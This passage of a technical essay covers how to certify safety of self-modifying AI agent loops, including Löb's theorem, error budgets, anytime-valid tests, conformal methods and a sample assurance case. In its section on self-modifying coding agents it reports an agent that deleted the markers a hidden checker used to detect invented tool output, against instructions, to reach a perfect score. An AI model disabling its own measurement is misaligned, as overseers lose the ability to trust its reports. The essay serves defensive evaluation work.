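The agent needs a proof of this in T, but T can't prove step 2. For the false statement 0 = 1, step 2 becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem extends this result by showing that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. Here, T would already have to prove that every action open to the new version is at least as good as the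 default, which would make the default the worst possible choice. So the agent can't approve even a rewrite that leaves its proof checker unchanged.

Giving the agent step 2 as an extra axiom causes a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. It concludes that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so none presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. It resembles the case of the two processes that each relied on the other to reach 1 eventually. If the button had to be pressed by pass 20, the version running on that pass could not leave it to a later one.

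### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to have each version approve only successors that use a weaker theory. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 extend T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent using T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites the agent is using T0 and can't approve another.

Another way is to restrict the claims. Fallenstein and Soares cite a result that gives an infinite sequence of sound systems, each able to prove that certain kinds of theorems of the next system are true, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The result covers only claims that a computable condition holds at every step n, such as "up to step n, the agent has not deleted the database". Safety properties typically have this form, so the restriction excludes little that a safety certificate needs. But the agent still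 needs a formal model of its environment, as a Gödel machine does.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport replace proof with expected utility because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that reasons this way never strictly prefers to modify itself. One version of the result assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with its own other decisions, and they call their reliance on this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They present all their results as sketches. Fallenstein and Soares say that an earlier probabilistic approach ran into the procrastination paradox again.

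A certificate's author has an easier option, because the author is outside the loop. The author can list T's soundness as an assumption, as people already do when they rely on Lean. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since it only limits what the loop can prove about itself. T may well be able to prove that a new proof checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, since this is a fact about two programs. Under this approach, the loop can make its checker faster but can't change what the checker accepts.

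### Every gate has to reject some improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can always finish and accept a new version exactly when that version is better than the old one. For any such gate, someone could write a version that runs a built-in copy of the gate on its own code, then works badly if the gate accepts and well if the gate rejects, so either decision is wrong. The paper also rules out a gate that makes random errors but is right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate.

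This theorem rules out a check that accepts every harmless change and rejects every harmful one, but a certificate only needs the check to reject the harmful ones. A gate that compares a protected module with its original does this for that module by rejecting every change to it, including harmless ones.

Both halves are achievable if "better" means a higher score on a test with a time limit and the number of candidates is finite. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of changes that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

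### An error budget for self-changes

Statistical tests can replace proofs, but each test has a small chance of error. Suppose the repair loop may rewrite its prompt, and the certificate requires every version's per-pass failure rate to stay below 0.5%. Each new version must complete n trial passes without a failure before the loop adopts it. A version with a failure rate at or above the limit gets through with probability at most 0.995ⁿ, which is 5% for 600 trials. But if the loop proposes 40 versions exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%.

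The solution is to share one error budget, α, among all the tests. The first test gets α/2, the second α/4, the third α/8 and so on. These add up to α, so by the union bound the probability of *ever* adopting a version at or above the limit is at most α. The cost is that later tests need more evidence. Test k needs about

n = ln(2ᵏ/α) / 0.005

trials without a violation. A schedule that shrinks more slowly, α/(k(k+1)), also adds up to α. With α = 5%, the two compare as follows:

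| Test | Allowed error, halving | Clean trials needed | Allowed error, slower schedule | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 736 | 1 in 40 | 736 |
| 10th | 1 in 20,480 | 1,981 | 1 in 2,200 | 1,536 |
| 20th | 1 in 21 million | 3,364 | 1 in 8,400 | 1,803 |
| 40th | 1 in 22 trillion | 6,129 | 1 in 32,800 | 2,075 |

Good versions also become less likely to pass as the tests go on. A version with a failure rate of 0.05%, a tenth of the allowed rate, passes the first test 69% of the time. It would pass the fortieth 5% of the time with halving and 35% of the time on the slower schedule. A longer test that allows a few violations would reject fewer good versions.

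The guarantee requires the software to freeze each new version before drawing its trials, and to draw fresh trials for every test, because reused trials are no longer reliable evidence. Failed attempts use up their share of the budget, and restarting the loop must not reset the count. The trials must also resemble the states the new version will meet, which is hard to ensure because each version produces its own states. If the trials do resemble those states, the risk over 20 passes is at most 15%, made up of 5% for adopting a bad version and 20 × 0.5% = 10% for ordinary failures.

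### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply such a budget to a system that adopts a change only if fresh evidence shows that it raises a fixed score. They prove that the probability of ever adopting a change that doesn't raise the score is at most the budget. The tests needn't be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. With their simplest test, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many comparisons.

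The method was tested on a program that tunes a numerical integration routine, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 passes each. When the program adopted any change that looked better in eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of runs included a change that didn't help. With the budget, no runs did, but they used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test of each change also made no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than the budget did.

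In a second simulation, the budget lowered the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect rather than harmful ones. When the largest possible improvements were small, the loop with the budget adopted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test. This was partly because each test was limited to 512 observations. The chance of confirming a given small improvement within that limit fell from 23.6% on the first test to 1.0% on the fortieth, and even the best possible test would have reached only 4.0%.

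The one demonstration with real training tested only two changes. The system adopted the first, a change to an image classifier's learning rate that raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. It rejected the second, which had looked 0.4 points better in development, because it showed no gain on fresh evidence. Two attempts are too few to tell whether the error rate holds over a long run. Wu and colleagues also no longer count several of their earlier training results as certified.

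If the evidence for each change can't grow, a fixed risk budget eventually brings progress almost to a halt. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates an example with a million proposed changes and a budget that allows one unsafe acceptance on average. Counting each good change accepted as 1, the total benefit is at most about 87 for a gate that has to classify changes from ambiguous evidence, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that can verify safety.

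### Self-modifying coding agents

Most existing systems use benchmarks without an error budget. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents and picks one on each pass, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has dropped. Over 80 passes, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents all used the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old.

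The agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents. Some other systems leave less fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications is editable. Live-SWE-Agent revises its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement, so a high score may be a poor reason to build on an agent.

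Zhang and colleagues documented an agent that raised its score by disabling the measurement. Its model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. A hidden checker then searched the model's own writing for those markers, which would show that it was imitating a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool output, but the checker could no longer detect it.

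Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could read the checking code. Hiding the checker therefore helped, but it was not enough, because the agent still controlled the evidence that the checker read.

### What the loop must not be able to write

The loop should not be able to write to the gate, the logs, the test data or the record of how much error budget remains. Wu and colleagues require this separation, and their guarantee doesn't cover changes to the protected part. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, enforces the rule in software. It scores each solution in a separate sandbox, never gives the agent access to the private test data, and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. It also holds unusually large gains for review, which is sensible because a sudden jump may mean that the agent has found a flaw in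 the test.

This rule has drawbacks. The loop can't repair a faulty gate, so the fault lasts until a person notices it. Two of the verifiers that the Infinity Machine's operators wrote for it remained exploitable for a full pass. The rule also blocks legitimate improvements. In the experiment with invented tool output, the line of agents that made real progress began by improving the logging, which a ban on editing logs would have prevented. And a fixed test becomes less informative as more versions approach a perfect score. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes self-improving agents as often hitting an "evaluation ceiling".

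People will therefore need to update the gate from time to time, and each update needs its own evidence. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new evaluators on the same frozen set of candidates and comparing both with a protected reference. For the repair loop, this would mean running both gates on a set of edits that people have already judged and examining every edit on which the gates disagree.

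Such updates should be rare if the repair loop uses the exact gate, and the loop can then rewrite its prompt without running any trials for the validation module. With the original gate, every new prompt would need at least 736 clean trial passes, even though the loop usually finishes in about four.

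## Testing the whole run and writing the certificate

The bounds so far start from the failure rate of one pass, so they need an assumption about how passes affect each other. Running the complete loop many times removes the need for that assumption. Each run counts as one trial, which fails if the run violates the safety property at any point, so it doesn't matter whether an error on pass 3 led to one on pass 12. The runs also include later states, such as tangled code and resubmitted edits, as often as the loop actually produces them.

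### How many clean runs are enough

The calculation is the same as for a test set, with whole runs in place of test inputs. If the loop violates the property in a fraction q of runs, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

| To show a failure rate below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
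| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of clean runs needed is roughly 3/q, so a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many runs. The repair loop averages about four passes per run, so 299 runs take about 1,200 passes. Testing single passes and applying the union bound over 20 passes would require 5,990 clean passes to reach the same 1% limit.

To have a 95% chance of passing, which means completing 299 runs without a failure, a loop needs a true failure rate of about 0.017%, roughly a sixtieth of the limit. The repair loop with its original gate, which fails in 2.0% of runs, would pass about one time in 400. A loop whose failure rate is below the limit is more likely to pass a test that allows one failure, but that test needs 473 runs.

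The runs must be independent, and their tasks must come from the same mix that the loop will handle in use. Runs are not independent if the agent carries notes from one to the next or if testers repeat a few tasks many times. If the code base largely determines the outcome, 299 clean runs on ten code bases are little better evidence than ten runs, which show only that the failure rate is below 26%. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) warns that in a collection where 46% of the tasks come from one project, django, a good average can hide failures in smaller projects. A project that contributes three clean runs could still have a failure rate of 60%.

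Whole-run testing also takes a lot of work to maintain. Vin and colleagues point out that when engineers test a system as one block, any change to it invalidates all the earlier tests. If they certify the components separately, they need to retest only the ones that changed, but they have to justify how the results combine.

### Stopping when the results look good

These sample sizes are valid only if the testers fix them in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 runs because a test of that length allows one failure. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, this approach raises the chance of wrongly passing the loop from 5% to 7.6%. If the team keeps extending the test whenever the result is disappointing, it will eventually pass the loop.

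Bhardwaj and colleagues use an *anytime-valid* certificate to solve this problem. It works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets before each run that the run will be clean. For a limit of 1% and a bet of size λ,

- a clean run multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.01λ;
- a failed run multiplies it by 1 − 0.99λ.

The average multiplier is exactly 1 if the true failure rate is 1%, and at most 1 if the rate is higher, so the tester can't expect to make money unless the loop is better than the limit. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 times its starting value. The team can therefore check the stake after every run and issue the certificate as soon as it reaches that level.

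With λ = 1, the certificate takes 302 clean runs, only three more than the fixed test. But each failure cuts the stake to a hundredth of its value, which takes 463 more clean runs to recover. With λ = 0.5, the certificate takes 601 clean runs, and each failure adds 137. The tester can change the bet between runs, but must set it before seeing the next result. Dividing the stake among several bet sizes is also valid.

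Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software on 8,000 simulated sequences of 500 missions, with the true success rate set exactly at the 80% limit. For the worst of six bet sizes, 4.71% of the sequences wrongly earned a certificate, within the allowed 5%. No agents took part, so the simulation tests only the arithmetic and the code.

The method allows many kinds of dependence between runs, but it requires a bad loop's chance of success to stay at or below the limit *given the results of all earlier runs*. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how the test can fail when this condition is broken. Suppose the limit is a 50% success rate, and a single coin toss decides whether every run succeeds or every run fails. Each run has a 50% chance of success, but with λ = 1 the stake passes 20 after eight successes, so the loop wrongly earns a certificate half the time. Repeating the same few tasks could have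 a similar effect. Betting scores correct for the choice of when to stop, but not for a poor choice of tasks.

The certificate also doesn't cover later deterioration. In another check, the software issued a certificate after 14 missions, and the certificate stayed in force even after the next 340 missions all failed. This is correct, because the theorem concerns whether the stake ever reaches 20, so the team has to set an expiry rule separately. The system also has to stay the same during the test. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies anytime-valid testing to language models, requires the model to be fixed before the testers draw their sample.

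### Conformal prediction when outputs shape later inputs

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a margin for the next prediction. In its basic form, it scores past cases by how wrong the model was and sets a threshold near the 95th percentile of those scores. The next case has at least a 95% probability of scoring below the threshold if it is *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. An agent can use this threshold to decide when to ask for help.

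Each pass in a loop depends on the ones before it, so the passes are not exchangeable. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods don't directly cover such runs.

One guarantee still holds if the whole run counts as a single case. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) studied agents that follow written directions through buildings. With thresholds based on individual steps, the correct action was included less often than promised in most settings. The researchers instead gave each route one score, taken from its worst step, which allowed steps within a route to depend on each other in any way. When the calibration and test routes came from the same buildings, the share of routes with the correct action included at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. In new buildings, that share fell below the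 target.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the same idea to agents that use tools. Each run gets a risk score, and the software accepts the run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise hands it to a person. To keep the average rate of accepted failures at or below α, they choose the highest threshold for which

(1 + accepted failures among n past runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For α = 1%, 99 past runs with no accepted failures are enough, compared with 299 in the whole-run test. Fewer are needed because this guarantee averages over all the sets of past runs the team might have collected, so it doesn't give 95% confidence that the threshold chosen from this particular set is safe. The 1% is a share of all runs, so if the software accepts only a tenth of them, up to 10% of the accepted runs can be failures.

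Using the score to send the agent back for another try changes the runs, so the team would need to calibrate again with retries included. Stopping rules cause a related problem. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) proves a conformal guarantee for agents that debate for a number of rounds fixed in advance, but the guarantee no longer applies if the debate stops as soon as the agents reach a confident answer.

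Feedback can also run from one version of a system to the next, because a new version collects different data from the version that supplied the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a version known to be safe and uses data from earlier versions to limit how much more likely the new version can be to take any given action. The guarantee bounds the expected loss, with a small allowance for how much the limit depends on any single observation. It requires a stable mix of tasks and known probabilities for the system's actions, and a company that rents a model may not be able to obtain those probabilities. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) add that the guarantee holds only for exact weights, which quickly become impractical to compute. Their own method aims for a bound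 that holds with high probability, but they prove it only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

The outside world may react to the new version as well. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a car whose driving changes how a pedestrian walks. They recalibrate after each update and add a safety margin calculated from an assumed limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. A similar limit on how people or other software react to a language model would be hard to justify.

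Online conformal methods avoid assuming exchangeability by raising the threshold after each miss and lowering it after each success. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) explains that this bounds the share of misses over the whole sequence if the system receives the true outcome each time. A long-run average does not suit the repair loop's safety property, because a single missing check makes the run a failure.

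### The certificate for the repair loop

Vin and colleagues' tool produces an *assurance case*, a structured argument that records which evidence supports which guarantee. The one-page certificate below does the same for the repair loop with its original gate. The test results, like the rates, are invented.

*Claim.* With 95% confidence, the probability that the code lacks an original validation check at any point in a run is below 4%.

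*Scope.* The claim covers bug fixes in this application, made with this model, prompt, gate and set of tools. Each run starts from code that a person has reviewed and has at most 20 passes. The claim does not cover new routes to the database that bypass the checks.

*Assumptions and evidence.*

| Figure | Assumption it rests on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 20 passes | Every pass finishes or times out, and the model can't alter the counter | Source code, and a test with a pass that hangs |
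| 5% of edits are unsafe | The share is the same on early and late passes | Human review of edits from every stage of a run |
| The gate misses 10% of unsafe edits | Rejections don't teach the model what the gate overlooks | The gate's verdicts on unsafe edits from late passes |
| 25% of passes finish the task | All tasks are about equally hard | Only one of 300 test runs reached the cap |
| Calculated risk: 2.0% per run | The three rates above hold on every pass | Wald's identity |
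| Measured risk: below 3.9% per run | The 300 test runs were independent and had the same mix of tasks as real use | Six runs lost a check |

*Expiry.* After 90 days, or immediately after any change to the model, prompt, gate, tools, task mix or cap.

The claim is based on the last row of the table, which doesn't use the three rates. The calculated risk is useful for predicting what would happen if an assumption failed. The 90-day period is a judgment about how quickly conditions change and isn't derived from a theorem.

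### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following risks:

| Change | Risk per run | Risk if all 20 passes run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| A tenth of tasks never finish | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| The gate misses 20% of unsafe edits instead of 10% | 3.9% | 18% |
| The gate misses 10% on pass 1, 20% on pass 2, and so on up to 100% | 6.7% | 55% |

The rising miss rate does the most damage, even though most runs end before it gets very high. It is also the easiest of these changes to overlook, because a test that covers only first passes would still show a miss rate of 10%.

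Changing assumptions one at a time can understate the risk. Tasks that never finish add only 0.7 percentage points to it on their own, but they keep the loop running into the passes where the gate is weakest. If a tenth of tasks never finish and the miss rate also rises, the risk is 11.5%.

The 300 test runs provide evidence against some of these possibilities. A risk of 6.7% would produce about 20 failures on average, but the testers found six. If some tasks were unfinishable, the number of failures would hardly change, but about 31 runs would reach the cap instead of one.

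### Events that end validity

| Event | What the team must redo |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | All the measured rates and the 300 runs |
| New tool or permission | The audit of what the agent can reach, then the 300 runs |
| Changed task mix | The 300 runs, on the new mix |
| Longer cap | The runs that reached the old cap |

The cap on passes survives a new model version, and so does the exact gate's protection, because neither depends on what the model proposes.

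A new tool may let the agent change something without passing through the gate. NVIDIA's "Policy Prover" verifies which permissions an agent's access policy grants. A team could run such a check after every policy change. It would establish what the agent is allowed to do, but not how often it misuses those permissions.

A change in the task mix is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone editing the system. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested models that classify network traffic and give a set of possible answers. When Li moved them to traffic from a different data set, the sets missed the correct answer every time, even in a case where the model's best guess was right 78% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. But 96% to 100% of the sets were empty, which was a visible sign of it.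 For the repair loop, a sudden rise in rejected edits or in runs that reach the cap might be a similar warning.

Raising the cap from 20 passes to 40 wouldn't change the runs that finished within 20, as long as the model isn't told how many passes remain. If the testers saved the state of the runs that the old cap cut off, they need to continue only those.

Some deterioration will match none of these events. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proves that its method rarely certifies an unsafe setting, but only for periods when safe settings stay safe. A team can watch for deterioration by starting a second betting score that rises when runs fail, and suspending the certificate if that score reaches 20.

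### Who asks for such evidence

Vin and colleagues note that assurance cases are already common in certification for civil aviation, defence and infrastructure. They illustrate their method with a hypothetical regulator that requires a car to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead in a given share of cases, with a given confidence. That requirement has the form of a whole-run claim. No regulator or standards body appears to require such a bound for AI agent loops yet, so the reviewer will usually be a customer or a colleague.

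### Questions for a reviewer

1. Did the team fix the number of test runs in advance? If not, did it use an anytime-valid method and set each bet before seeing the result?
2. How many different tasks and code bases did the runs cover, and does one of them dominate?
3. Did any test run inherit files or notes from an earlier one?
4. What happened to runs that crashed or returned nothing? In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, 1,365 of 2,000 planned missions gave no usable output, and the models may have been likelier to fail on those. If ten more of the repair loop's 300 runs had crashed and counted as failures, the bound would rise from 3.9% to about 8%.
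5. How often would the people or software judging the runs overlook a violation? If they catch only 80% of missing checks, the 3.9% bound becomes 4.9%.
6. Did they examine every accepted version of the code, or only the final one?
7. Does the failure rate refer to all runs or only to those whose results someone will use?
8. Does the gate block an action before it happens? Bhardwaj and colleagues note that some controls let a tool run and only withhold its result, which is too late for a payment.
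9. If the gate itself crashes, does the loop stop or carry on without it?
10. If another model acts as the gate, did the team measure its miss rate on this writer's unsafe edits?
11. Which two assumptions would do the most damage if both were wrong?
12. Who will notice when the provider updates the model, and can that person stop the loop?
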